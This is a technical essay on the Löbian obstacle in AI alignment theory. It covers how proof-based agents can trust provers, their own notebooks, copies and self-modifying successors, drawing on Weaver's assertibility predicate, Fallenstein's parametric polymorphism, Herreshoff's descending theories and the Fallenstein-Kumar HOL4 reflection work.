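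Weaver does not consider such a prover, but the proof of his Theorem 3.2 can be used to show that the difficulty is real. Suppose A is false, and pick any number m. By stage m, ■ᵐA counts as false. The sentence "for some k, ■ᵏA" would count as false at that stage only if ■ᵏA did so for every k, and those with more than m boxes have not joined yet. So at stage m the implication

if ■ᵏA for some k, then ■ᵐA

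has a false conclusion and a premise that does not count as false. The implication therefore joins the collection, and PA■ does not prove it. Since the agent does not know in advance whether A is true, it has no general rule for replacing the unknown number by a definite one.

Weaver's remark about the release *rule* supports the same conclusion. The rule lets a reasoner infer A after proving ■A. Weaver uses it in other papers but leaves it out of PA■ because it complicates Theorem 3.1. If a proof of A used the rule k times, the theorem would give only A preceded by k + 1 black boxes. An agent that knew only that such a proof existed would not know k.

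The designers could again add a licence for "some number of black boxes", but they would first have to check that PA■ never proves "for some k, ■ᵏA" when A is false. Theorem 3.2 does not cover this, since no finite stage adds that sentence to the collection. Continuing Weaver's construction for one stage beyond all the finite ones appears to settle the question, because that stage adds the sentence and still excludes the axioms.

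This result is fragile. If axiom 3 worked in both directions, the agent could infer "■ᵏ(0 = 1) for some k" from "it is assertible that ■ᵏ(0 = 1) for some k". By Löb's theorem for ■, PA■ would then prove "■ᵏ(0 = 1) for some k" outright, and the new licence would permit every action. Even with axiom 3 as it stands, an equal prover would adopt the new licence too, and might then put any number of black boxes in front of it. The same objection applies one level up.

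So Weaver's predicate solves the original problem, in which the display shows only what the prover has proved outright. It also solves the disjunctive and general cases that layered licences could not solve. But it does not let the agent rely on a prover that shows everything the agent itself would act on, unless the prover also shows a number.

### Combining lemmas and making plans

An agent that acts on sentences without believing them still has to reason with them, and Weaver's axioms let it do so. Suppose one prover reports A₁, another reports A₂, and the agent needs both. It has ■A₁ and ■A₂, so by axiom 2 it has ■(A₁ and A₂). By axiom 5, anything that follows from the two lemmas is also assertible, so the agent can draw every conclusion a believer could, but only as assertible. If one lemma has more black boxes than the other, capture adds the missing ones.

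■ handles observed facts more easily than □ does, an advantage that neither Weaver nor Fallenstein discusses. Suppose the agent has proved that A makes the pump safe provided that the casing holds. With layered licences, the report gives the agent □(if the casing holds, X is safe). To reach □(X is safe), it would need a proof in PA that the casing holds, and PA has no axioms about casings. The designers could fix this by including the agent's recorded observations among the axioms to which □ refers. ■ needs no such fix, because the agent has observed that the casing holds, capture makes this assertible, and axiom 5 completes the argument. Capture is also easier to accept here than as a general law, since the agent has a justification for what it has observed.

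The agent can now plan to wait for the prover as well. We saw that it can prove "B or □B" in advance, where B is the sentence "if A appears on the display, then X is safe". The disjunctive argument turns this into ■B, which justifies the plan. This step assumes that A either will or will not appear, which is harmless because "A appears on the display" is about a display and does not contain ■.

The agent reaches a contradiction if it assumes that 0 = 1 is not assertible. This would be a natural minimum to assume about its own standard for acting, since it acts as if assertible sentences were true. We know that ¬L is assertible, so if L were assertible too, then 0 = 1 would be. The assumption therefore implies that L is not assertible. But that is what L states, and the agent has already proved ¬L.

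In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, Weaver (2025) proves the corresponding result for a system that also has predicates for truth and meaning. In that system 0 = 1 is "not not assertible", which he reads constructively as "we cannot rule out the possibility" that it is assertible. He proves that the system is consistent, so this strange result is not a contradiction. He thinks the result is correct, since nothing outside mathematics guarantees that the axioms we come to accept will always be consistent.

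This means the box rule must remain a permission for the agent and never become a belief. The designers know from Theorem 3.2 that if PA is sound, the agent never acts on a false sentence of arithmetic. But if they tried to share this reassurance by giving the agent the axiom "0 = 1 is not assertible", the agent could prove anything. Acting without believing is therefore stable for an agent that combines lemmas or waits for a report, as long as nobody adds the belief that would explain its behaviour.

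It is less clear that the position is stable for an agent whose plans depend on its own later decisions. Such an agent knows that it will start a machine only after proving ■ᵏ(the machine is safe) for some k, but it does not yet know which k, so the problem of the unknown number returns even with no second machine. Weaver separately discusses the related problem of handing decisions to another agent, with less confidence. He told Muehlhauser that he feels "something essential is missing" from the current description of the Löbian obstacle.

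## Chains of reliance and who did the proof

Weaver's relaxed rules let the agent start the pump based on a report, but they fail when the prover follows the same rules and does not show how many boxes its result carries. A may then be on the display only because the prover saw it on a third machine, which may have seen it on a fourth. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* uses a parable to argue that the agent has a good reason not to start the pump in this case.

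### The thesis advisor's theorem

A young mathematician is asked about a problem and says it follows from a theorem in "cohistonomical tomolopy", an invented field. The theorem is surprising, so the questioner asks for the proof. She heard the theorem from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor uses exactly the same system of reasoning as she does and states theorems only after checking the proof, so she feels compelled to accept it. She also knows that her advisor's proof consists of having heard the theorem from her own advisor.

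In this world history has no beginning, and the line of advisors goes back forever. Each advisor accepted the theorem because the previous one had stated it. The questioner objects that nobody has ever proved it. The student replies that infinitely many people have, each with a slightly different proof, because each cites a different advisor.

Each advisor examined the one before as carefully as our agent examines the prover, and no single link looks faulty. But the advisors could have passed down 0 = 1 in the same way. A reader of the post suggested that in an infinite history somebody would eventually have noticed a false theorem. Another answered that the advisors represent deterministic programs, which can't depart from their rules to question the results.

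Fallenstein concludes from the parable that a reasoner may accept a theorem because an equal reasoner has proved it, but only if finitely many links separate the first reasoner from somebody who did the actual proof. A chain of reliance that ends this way is *well-founded*. To guarantee such an ending, a solution to the problem of naturalistic trust needs some quantity that decreases with every step back along the chain and reaches zero at the actual proof.

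In the hierarchy PA+1, PA+2 and so on, that quantity is the strength of the system, and two machines of equal strength cannot in general use each other's bare reports. Fallenstein finds this unsatisfactory and points out that the number of boxes in Weaver's layered licences can serve as the quantity instead. Suppose a display shows A with the number 1584, meaning that the machine has established A with 1584 boxes in front. A machine that relies on this display may show A too, but only with 1585 or higher. Anyone who starts from a display of 1585 and follows the reports back will find a number of at most 1584, then at most 1583, and will reach the machine that proved A after at most 1585 steps.

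The number only limits how far away the proof can be. All these machines reason in PA, so if PA is sound, a high number does not make the lemma any less certain. The advisors in the parable could not number their statements this way. If one of them showed 1585, the numbers would run out after at most 1585 steps, but the line would go on. An agent that requires a number therefore rejects everything the advisors say, but it can still use a lemma from any machine that can give one.

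### Does a chain of sound systems have to end?

Fallenstein says that the parable cannot literally happen with a sound proof system. Each advisor would need a weaker system than the one used by the person who relies on her, and such a sequence would have to stop. Fallenstein had no formal proof of this but was fairly sure that something like it was true. Whether the sequence has to stop depends on how much each system proves about the next.

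If each system only has to prove that the next is consistent, the sequence need not stop. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, recount a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that there is an endless sequence of sound systems, all extending PA, in which each proves the consistency of the next. A computer program can list these systems. For the pump's lemma, consistency is enough to get from "the next system proves A" to A. Advisors using these systems could therefore form an endless chain, each accepting A from the advisor using the next system.

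The student also says it is "obvious by induction" that every advisor in the whole line checked the previous one. The same theorem shows that PA cannot prove the corresponding claim about any sequence of consistent extensions of PA that a program can list. The proof uses Löb's theorem again. Suppose PA did prove that every system in the sequence proves the consistency of the next, and let E be the statement that all the systems are inconsistent.

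1. Suppose PA proves E. Every system in the sequence includes PA, so every system proves that the next one is inconsistent.
2. Every system also proves that the next one is consistent, so every system is inconsistent, and E is true.
3. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □E → E. By Löb's theorem it proves E.
4. Steps 1 and 2 now apply without the supposition, and all the systems really are inconsistent.

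Albert Visser found a sequence with much stronger links, in which each system proves the whole soundness schema for the next and could therefore accept any report from it. Łełyk and Walsh give a version that starts from a weak fragment of PA. System n consists of the fragment and the soundness schema for system n + 1, unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. In that case, system n is the fragment alone, and the chain of trust stops there. Assuming ZF is consistent, the chain never stops.

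All of Visser's systems are consistent. If ZF were inconsistent, the chain would be finite and end in a consistent fragment of arithmetic, so system 0 would be consistent. ZF can prove this implication. If system 0 were inconsistent, ZF could therefore verify this by calculation and deduce its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The consistency of each later system then follows from that of the one before it.

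But the systems are not sound. Łełyk and Walsh note that they are not 1-consistent, and we can show that they all prove a falsehood, namely that ZF is inconsistent. Let E now be the statement that every system in the sequence proves this falsehood. If the fragment proves E, then each system proves that the next one proves ZF inconsistent, and so, by the soundness schema, it proves that ZF is inconsistent. (A system lacks the schema only if there is an actual contradiction in ZF, which the system can check.) So if the fragment proves E, then E is true. The fragment can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves E.

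This is very nearly the situation in the parable. Infinitely many consistent systems each have a finite, correct formal proof that ZF is inconsistent, so the student's boast about infinitely many proofs would be accurate. But each proof depends on the next system having one too, and none of them contains a contradiction in ZF.

Sound systems cannot form a sequence of this kind, at least if a program can list it. Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh showed this using 2-consistency, a condition weaker than soundness. A 2-consistent system proves no false sentence of the form "there is a number x such that, for every number y, …", where the rest is mechanically checkable. No program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent systems in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. A system that proves the whole soundness schema for another also proves the other's 2-consistency, so Fallenstein's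 guess is right for sound advisors who can accept *every* report from the one before. Łełyk and Walsh study sequences that no program can list. Some endless sequences are then possible, depending on how one describes the sequence in arithmetic.

Fallenstein also sensed "ordinals entering the picture", and they do for a still stronger kind of trust. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) study systems that can express statements about sets of numbers as well as numbers. They place one system below another if the second proves that the first is right about every statement of the form "for every set of numbers, …", where the rest is about numbers. Among systems that include a modest base theory and are in fact right about such statements, there is no infinite descending sequence, whether or not a program can list it. Each of these systems therefore has an ordinal,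 its *reflection rank*, which decreases with every step down. For many systems, this rank equals the ordinal that logicians already use to measure strength. The rank satisfies Fallenstein's principle, but it doesn't help the agent trust an equal, because two machines with the same system have the same rank, whereas their number of boxes can differ.

### Whether the world is infinite

Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that an endless line of advisors needs an infinite world, and that infinite worlds cause trouble anyway. For example, the total value of everything that happens in one may be undefined. The post quotes some of his jokes on the subject. In one, people own a Porsche for every natural number, but at each time t they have to trade Porsche number t for a BMW. They always have Porsches left, but each one is eventually traded away. As in the parable, nothing goes wrong at any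 particular step.

Fallenstein agrees that the real world is probably finite, but replies that ordinary mathematics can describe infinite worlds and that PA can carry out much of that mathematics. If a way of trusting other reasoners would lead the advisors to accept 0 = 1, one may be able to turn their story into a formal proof of 0 = 1, which would be finite however long the line of advisors was.

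The post's example is PA\*, the system that contains its own soundness schema. We already know that PA\* is inconsistent, but according to Fallenstein one could also show this by formalising the parable. The post does not include the translation. One possible version still uses Löb's theorem but keeps the advisors. The student is person 0, her advisor is person 1, and so on. The theorem is 0 = 1, and person n states it exactly when PA\* proves that person n + 1 states it. The diagonal lemma provides a formula for "person n states the theorem" that satisfies this rule.

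1. **Everyone states the theorem.** Suppose PA\* proves this. Then for every n, PA\* proves that person n + 1 states the theorem, so by the rule person n states it. PA\* can follow this argument, and Löb's theorem gives a proof that everyone states the theorem.
2. **If anyone states the theorem, it is true.** Suppose PA\* proves this, and suppose person n states the theorem. By the rule, PA\* proves that person n + 1 states it, so PA\* also proves 0 = 1. By the soundness axiom for 0 = 1, it follows that 0 = 1. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of the claim in bold.
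3. **0 = 1.** This follows from the other two lines.

If the advisors use PA instead of PA\*, line 1 still holds, so PA proves that everyone in the line announces 0 = 1. Line 2 fails because PA has no soundness axiom for 0 = 1. PA avoids contradiction because it does not let us infer from anyone's announcement that the theorem is true, and our agent cannot use the display for the same reason.

Fallenstein's reply answers the objection for formal systems, because the consistency of PA\* does not depend on the size of the universe. But an engineer can still take some comfort in finiteness, because if history has a beginning and each machine relies only on reports that already exist, every chain of reports has an earliest member. One reader of the post proposed arranging the advisors themselves this way, so that the earliest states only what she can prove in some formal system and each later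 one trusts her predecessor by an axiom.

Even in a finite world, machines could rely on each other in a circle if a machine can rely on something that has not happened yet. Łełyk and Walsh point out that no finite circle of consistent systems can have each one proving the consistency of the next. If such a circle existed, the first system could combine the consistency proofs to prove its own consistency.

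### The notebook problem

A MIRI workshop in the summer of 2015 produced two puzzles that test the principle on chains of more ordinary length. In the notebook problem, an agent has almost run out of internal storage and starts writing its results in a notebook. It proves a difficult statement X and writes down X without the proof. A week later it needs X again and finds the entry. The agent knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it concludes □X, but for the usual reason it cannot conclude X.

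This chain has one link, which leads to the agent's own proof. The parable gives no reason to avoid using such an entry, so refusing to use it does not protect the agent. Layered licences let the agent act on the entry. The agent could also write a 0 next to each statement it has proved outright, so that anyone who later relied on the notebook would know how many boxes to add.

A reader of Fallenstein's post described a useless notebook. On Saturday an AI reasons that it knew X on Friday and is a rational thinker, so X must be true, although it kept no proof. But on Friday it believed X only because it had known X on Thursday, and so on. The parable has the same structure, with several advisors in place of one thinker on different days. An entry that reads "proved on Tuesday" ends the chain, while one that reads "known on Friday" does not. The number beside an entry must go up by one each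 day if the agent re-derives the entry every morning from the previous day's, but it can stay the same if the agent only copies the old entry and its 0, because copying is not a further act of trust.

### What counts as one's own reasoning

It is hard to maintain that the notebook is a problem because it lies outside the agent, whereas internal memory is part of the agent's own reasoning. When the laptop restarts after its program has recorded that a proof exists, the record is on a hard drive inside the case, but the owner could move that drive to another computer.

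Even an agent that runs without interruption has to read its own records. Suppose it is writing a proof of a thousand lines and derives line 900 from lines 3 and 899. It fetches line 3 from memory instead of proving it again. If it treated everything it fetched as a report, it would get □(line 3) instead of line 3, and could never finish a long proof. So any machine that proves things must read some stored sentences as theorems, and its designers have to decide which ones.

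In the laptop example, the program saves the sentence "a proof of X exists", so after the restart it has □X. The programmer could instead have had it save X itself to a file and load everything in that file as theorems. The program would then have X after the restart and could use it at once. The two designs differ only in how the program stores and reads the result.

Whether the file is safe to load depends on its history. Suppose the file was empty at the start, and the program adds a sentence only after deriving it from PA's axioms and sentences already in the file. Then every sentence in the file is a theorem of PA, because the file is in effect one long proof with most of the working left out. This holds whether one program wrote it or a hundred copies did on different laptops. The designers can see that the file contains only theorems of PA without assuming that PA is sound. They need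 to know that the file began empty and that each addition relied only on earlier entries, which makes every chain of reliance in it well-founded.

That history is an empirical matter, and a machine can learn little about it from the memory alone, as another reader's question shows. Somebody could build an AI with the same code and put "2 + 2 = 5 is true" in its memory, perhaps with a false memory of having worked it out. The AI could check a complete record of its past reasoning against its code, but the reader notes that this would take as much work as redoing the calculations. A forger could as easily write a false 0 beside an entry in the notebook. Neither calling a memory one's own nor counting boxes protects against this. In both cases the agent depends on facts about how the record got there, as it does with the prover's display.

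### The imitation problem

In the workshop's other puzzle, our agent is trying to prove that its pump is safe to start, which will take a great deal of computing. Through a window, it sees an exact copy of itself start an identical pump in a situation that is the same in every relevant way. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it seems the agent could skip the computation and start its own pump.

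Layered licences do not allow this, because starting a pump does not reveal how many boxes the copy's licence had. (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, avoid proofs of this kind by studying agents that maximise expected utility.)

A reader of the workshop's list of problems argued that the agent *should* refuse to copy. Suppose Omega, an imaginary being whose predictions are always right, tells the agent that it is about to take some action. The agent takes only provably safe actions, so it concludes that this one is safe, and takes it. The prediction comes true, but Omega could have named any action. The reader concluded that some particular version of the agent must actually have verified each decision.

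The agent can get into the same trouble without a predictor. If it may copy what it sees its double do, it should presumably also copy what it can *prove* its double does. Suppose the agent starts the pump if it finds a proof in PA that its double starts one, and the double runs the same program. Let S be the sentence "this program starts the pump". If S has a proof, the program will eventually find it and start the pump. PA proves this conditional, □S → S, from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S. The program therefore finds a proof of S and starts the pump, although nobody has shown that the pump is safe.

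Two FairBots cooperate for essentially the same reason, but they need to prove only what the two programs will do. In the pump case, the proof causes the pump to start but doesn't affect whether the casing will hold.

The imitation problem gained a further condition in response to the objection about Omega. The agent must know that its copy is deciding for itself rather than imitating another copy, or at least that the chain of copies is well-founded. The copy therefore cannot be identical to the agent in every respect, because the agent has information about a copy and the one that decides for itself does not. An exact double would also be standing at a window, watching either a third agent or the first.

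The condition rules out Omega's trick, but it may still leave the agent unable to act. If the agent knows that its copy proved "X is safe" with no boxes, it can derive □(X is safe), which is a licence to act. If it knows only that the chain of copies is well-founded, then someone in the chain has done the proof, and the agent's designers would have good reason to let it go ahead. But the agent doesn't know how many copies lie between it and that proof, so it has no particular licence to act on unless its copy shows it that number.

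## Trusting an equal reasoner that will act on its own

In the cases so far, another machine displays a lemma or starts a pump of its own, and the agent then decides how to respond. Suppose instead that the agent is considering whether to switch on a successor, a second machine that will run the pump from now on and act on its own proofs. The agent has to judge the successor's actions in advance, because it will never get to review them.

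### Approving actions in advance

An agent needs only one instance of the soundness schema to use the lemma on the display. To approve a successor, it needs a general guarantee because, as Weaver points out, it has to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make.

If the successor takes an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe, the guarantee that the agent needs is this:

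for every action n, □(n is safe) → n is safe.

Löb's theorem makes this guarantee useless. Let B be the sentence "every action is safe". If PA proves B, then for each n it proves that n is safe, and by the guarantee every n is safe, which is B. So if PA proves the guarantee, it also proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. PA can therefore prove the guarantee only if it proves that every action is safe, in which case the successor doesn't need to be careful.

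The agent could do without the guarantee if it worked out exactly what the successor would do and checked each action itself, but then the successor would save it no thinking. A planner with unlimited computing power does something similar when it plans for every contingency before its first move. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, considers successors that are far more intelligent than the machines that build them and whose choices those machines cannot foresee. The word "Vingean" refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge. A 2015 post by Abram Demski, also called *Vingean Reflection*, covers open problems from that summer's MIRI workshop and defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an action without fully planning what it will do later.

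The post notes that layered licences do not remove the obstacle. A successor with the same relaxed rule acts on "n is safe" with any number of boxes in front, and the agent would have to approve all those actions without knowing how many boxes there are.

Weaver mentions the simple solution of letting the second machine think but not act. It then becomes a prover again, so the agent can use its results with the box rule. For a program that rewrites its own code, the equivalent might be a ban on rewriting certain parts. But the agent then has to approve every action itself, which may defeat the purpose of having a successor.

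### Herreshoff's descending theories

In the hierarchy PA+1, PA+2 and so on, an agent can approve a successor one level down, but the levels eventually run out. The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describes Herreshoff's construction, nicknamed "Marcello's Waterfall", in which the levels never run out.

The obvious attempt fails because all the systems it uses are inconsistent. It takes an endless list of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each Tₙ consists of PA and the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. An agent in T₀ could then approve a successor in T₁, which could approve one in T₂, and no agent would ever be weaker than PA. But PA proves from the definition that each system proves the consistency of the next, and by the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay in the previous section, PA cannot prove this about any sequence of consistent systems that a program can list.

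Herreshoff's repair makes each soundness axiom conditional. Let ψ(n) be a property that PA can check for any particular number and that in fact holds of every number, although the systems cannot prove that it always holds. For example, ψ(n) may state that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF set theory. Tₙ now consists of PA and, for every sentence F, the axiom

if ψ(n), and Tₙ₊₁ proves F, then F.

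This choice of ψ essentially gives Visser's sequence from the previous section, which is consistent if ZF is. An agent in Tₙ only has to confirm ψ(n) by calculation to get the whole soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. As in Weaver's stronger form of the schema, F may contain variables for numbers, so the agent can approve all of its successor's actions at once.

In exchange, every agent in the sequence falsely believes that ψ fails for some number. We saw this for ZF, and the same argument from Löb's theorem works for any ψ.

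If an agent that works in T₇ reads the display and the prover works in T₈, the agent can check ψ(7) and conclude A from the report. It can also trust provers in T₉, T₁₀ and so on, because this trust passes down the list. It still cannot in general trust another machine that works in T₇, even an identical one, because Löb's theorem applies to T₇ as to any other system.

If a prover in T₈ reported the pump's lemma, the lemma would still be true despite the false claim about ψ, because T₈ is consistent and the lemma states that something checkable never happens. Consistency does not guarantee the truth of a claim that something eventually happens, such as "ψ fails for some number" or many of the goals one might give a machine.

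### The procrastination paradox

Suppose a machine has a button, and its goal is that somebody presses the button at some time, no matter when. Pressing takes a little effort, so at each step the machine leaves the button alone if it can prove that somebody will still press it. After each step a successor one level down takes over, with the same goal and the same rule. The agent in T₀ reasons as follows:

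1. Suppose I leave the button alone. My successor will then take some action, since it can always press the button itself.
2. It will act only after proving in T₁ that its action leads to somebody pressing the button.
3. Whatever T₁ proves is true, so somebody will press the button.
4. I may therefore leave it alone.

The agent in T₁ reasons the same way about the agent in T₂, and so on. Nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that somebody will.

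The agents can all be wrong without contradicting themselves because of their false belief about ψ. If ψ failed at some number m, Tₘ would add nothing to PA, so its agent could not trust a successor and would have to press the button itself. Every agent in the list is in effect relying on this last agent to press the button, but no such agent exists.

A chain of systems that really ends doesn't have this problem. An agent in PA+5 may leave pressing the button to an agent in PA+4, but after five steps an agent in PA has to press it. A comment under the LessWrong post *relating modal polymorphism to pa with soundness* makes the same point about finite descending chains. Sound systems in general also avoid the paradox, because if a sound system proves that somebody will press the button, somebody will.

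Demski's post mentions a modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, that avoids the paradox. If each system proves only that the next is consistent, the sequence can be sound, as we saw with the endless line of advisors. But an agent that can prove only that its successor is consistent can't believe the successor's proof that somebody will eventually press the button, so it presses the button itself.

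One could instead argue that the problem lies in the goal. If a late press were worth less than an early one, and a very late press almost nothing, endless delay would no longer look acceptable. But this rules out some goals that people have. Someone who wants a good civilisation to last indefinitely may not agree that some finite number of years would be almost as good.

### Parametric polymorphism

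Fallenstein's construction, which also appears in the 2013 paper, lets the agent and its successor use the same system. The system, which we can call PAκ, adds to PA a constant κ that stands for some natural number but does not state which one. Its new axioms are, for every formula F(κ):

if κ > 0, and PAκ proves F(κ), then F(κ − 1).

From here on, □ means provability in PAκ. These axioms refer to the system that contains them, as the axioms of the inconsistent system PA\* do. But each use of an axiom lowers κ by 1, and κ may already be 0, in which case the axiom does nothing.

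To see that PAκ is sound, we show that all its theorems are true whichever number κ stands for.

- **If κ is 0**, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the new axioms are true. The axioms of PA are true as well, and therefore so are the theorems.
- **If the theorems are all true when κ is n**, take κ to be n + 1. Suppose PAκ proves F(κ). Then F(n) is true, because theorems are true when κ is n, and F(n) is what the new axiom calls for. So the axioms are true when κ is n + 1, and hence the theorems are too.

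PAκ cannot prove κ > 0, because that theorem would be false when κ is 0. The same result also follows from taking F to be 0 = 1. The axiom then becomes "if κ > 0, then PAκ is consistent", so a proof of κ > 0 would let PAκ prove its own consistency.

The licence changes too. An agent may do X once it has proved that X is *safe for κ steps*, meaning that X itself is safe and nothing unsafe happens in the κ steps after it. Suppose the agent wants to switch on a successor with the same system and the same rule, which will take some action Y one step from now. The agent doesn't know what Y will be, but it can argue as follows:

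1. Switching on the successor does no harm in itself. If κ is 0, nothing more is needed.
2. The successor takes Y only if PAκ proves that Y is safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, it follows that Y is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Y happens one step from now, so this covers everything up to κ steps from now.
4. Switching on the successor is therefore safe for κ steps.

The agent can now approve its successor, and the successor can later approve its own by the same argument, and so on indefinitely without any loss of strength. The designers can conclude more than the agent can. They know that PAκ's theorems are true for every value of κ, so an action that the agent has proved safe for κ steps is safe for any number of steps.

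The agent also presses its button. Its goal is now for somebody to press the button within κ steps. It cannot rule out that κ is 0, which would require an immediate press, so it cannot justify waiting even one step.

### One step short

When the prover reports A, an agent in PAκ can infer

if κ > 0, then A.

A doesn't mention κ, so lowering κ by 1 doesn't change it. But the licence requires the pump to be safe even if κ is 0, and in that case the agent can't conclude anything from the report, so it does not start the pump.

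Demski observes that such an agent trusts a copy of itself on future decisions but not on the current one, and the axiom explains why. Suppose a copy decides that X is safe for κ steps. The agent can infer only that if κ > 0, X is safe for κ − 1 steps, which is one step too few. If the copy will decide one step from now, the step that passes in the meantime makes up the difference, but there is no such step if the copy is deciding now, as in the imitation problem.

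An odd consequence, which the post does not mention, is that the agent will not start the pump when A appears but will set a timer to start it one step later. If κ is 0, this is safe because setting the timer is harmless. If κ > 0, the agent has A, and the pump will be safe when it starts. The delay provides no new evidence about routine R or the casing.

Designers who find this silly could count the present action as the first of the κ steps. The licence would then require nothing when κ is 0, so "if κ > 0, then A" would be enough to start the pump at once. The argument about successors still works, and PAκ's soundness still protects the designers, because they can take κ to be 1 or more. But the agent still cannot copy its double's decision, which remains one step short. And if the prover displays whatever it would act on, it will show A after proving only "if κ > 0, then A". The agent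 then gets "if κ > 1, then A", and after k such links it gets "if κ > k, then A". An agent that doesn't know k therefore has the same problem as with the unknown number of boxes.

### An agent that inspects its own code

The same constructions give different results when the agent must decide whether to keep running. Most agents with a strict safety rule cannot prove that their own future decisions will be safe. The rule therefore doesn't permit them to stay switched on, but it may permit them to shut down, so they shut down. The workshop called this the AI suicide problem.

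An agent that uses T₇ trusts machines that use T₈ but not machines that use T₇, including itself. It doesn't have to destroy itself, but it does have to rewrite itself to use T₈, which may be a small change to its software. The next time it examines its code, it finds a machine that uses T₈ and rewrites itself to use T₉. Nothing is wrong with the agent on any of these occasions, and it would be better if it could inspect its code without changing it.

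An agent in PAκ can trust its future self. The future self uses the same system and the same licence, so the argument for approving a successor applies to it unchanged.

According to Demski's post, Yudkowsky objected that this passes the test only on a technicality, since the agent can trust its future self only because that self is in the future. The agent still wants to modify the machine that comes after it, but the change it wants is the same one that time will make anyway. The "one step short" result supports his objection, since the agent does not trust an identical machine that is deciding now. Demski was unsure how to state a stricter test that would capture the objection.

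### Self-replacement in a proof assistant

These arguments exist mostly on paper. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) carries out part of the programme in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them). HOL stands for higher-order logic, a much richer system than PA, and "model polymorphism" is the later name for parametric polymorphism. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein did the work because people who study only the mathematical theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie.

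They started with a description of HOL written inside HOL. They call the described system inner HOL and the system that contains the description outer HOL. Their aim was to prove, in outer HOL, that if inner HOL proves a sentence, the sentence holds. By Gödel's theorem this needs an extra assumption, and they assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size so large that one cannot reach it from below, either by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by uniting a smaller number of smaller sets. The argument has three parts:

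1. Earlier work by Kumar and others had proved in HOL4 that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of HOL.
2. The large cardinal provides enough room to build one particular model, which contains copies of the objects that outer HOL talks about.
3. For any given sentence, with one exception, a program then proves in HOL4 that the sentence is true in this model exactly when it holds in outer HOL.

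The exception is a sentence that mentions the type the model itself is made of. The model would have to contain a copy of that type, so the type would have to be smaller than itself. HOL lets users write statements that apply to any type, a feature called polymorphism. In its announcement, MIRI identifies this feature as the source of the most important difficulty that the theory had not led it to expect. The program has about 1,800 lines of code, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs.

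An agent with this result can believe a prover that uses ordinary HOL, but not one that also assumes the large cardinal. It stands where an agent in PA+1 stood. To go further, Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never do something unsafe, such as overwriting a certain file, but that may replace itself with a new version. They write Safe(t, v) for "version v, and any versions that it goes on to permit, behave safely for t updates", and LCA(t) for the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. The system accepts a new version v only with a proof in HOL of

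for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v).

Let v₀ be the first version. Engineers can verify Safe(0, v₀) in the ordinary way, because it concerns everything except the update mechanism. Safe(t + 1, v₀) also requires that Safe(t, v) hold for every version v that v₀ accepts. Each such version comes with a proof, and with t + 1 inaccessible cardinals one can build a model in which LCA(t) is true and conclude from the proof that Safe(t, v) holds. So LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).

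The number t plays the role of κ. Each update uses up one large cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to worry about. The first version therefore satisfies the condition it imposes on later ones, and a later version may use the same argument to justify its own update mechanism.

Concluding that the system is safe without limit still requires believing LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that is not uncommon in set theory, though most engineers will have no opinion on it. The result also concerns a reflection principle, not a working agent. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to build small model agents next and left an actual self-modifying system to future work.

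Many designers could avoid the large cardinals by never letting an update change the update mechanism. They would then need to verify the proof checker and trust its logic only once. A more recent proposal by Amin works this way. A language model, a person or a search procedure may propose any change to a system, along with evidence that the change preserves what matters, and a small independent checker accepts or rejects the change. The checker stays outside the part that changes, so nobody has to show that one checker may approve another, but the system can't improve its own checker.

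### Weaver's descending constants

Weaver offers a construction of his own, based on his assertibility predicate ■. It resembles Fallenstein's in using a number without a definite value, but it gives each agent a different one. He adds infinitely many constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on to the agents' common system, with the axioms

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on.

Ordinary numbers cannot satisfy all of these axioms at once, because they would have to decrease forever. But they can satisfy any finite collection of the axioms if the starting number is large enough. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so adding all of them creates no inconsistency.

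Let G be the sentence "the goal is achieved", and write ■^κ G for G with κ black boxes in front. Agent 1 may take an action once it has proved that the action leads to ■^κ₁ G. Agent 2 must prove that its action leads to ■^κ₂ G, and each later agent n must do the same for ■^κₙ G. Suppose Agent 1 is considering switching on Agent 2, and knows Agent 2's rule and that Agent 2 will take some action.

1. If Agent 1 switches on Agent 2, then Agent 2 takes some action n.
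2. By Agent 2's rule, the common system proves "if Agent 2 takes action n, then ■^κ₂ G".
3. Whatever the system proves is assertible, by Weaver's Theorem 3.1. So this implication is assertible.
4. Agent 2 does take action n, so by capture that is assertible too.
5. By axiom 5, ■^κ₂ G is assertible. That puts one more black box in front, and κ₂ + 1 is κ₁, so ■^κ₁ G.

Agent 1 may therefore switch on Agent 2, and Agent 2 may switch on Agent 3 by the same argument. Later agents appear to have stricter rules because they need fewer boxes. Weaver replies that the constants have no definite values, so the rules are "effectively equivalent", and suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number.

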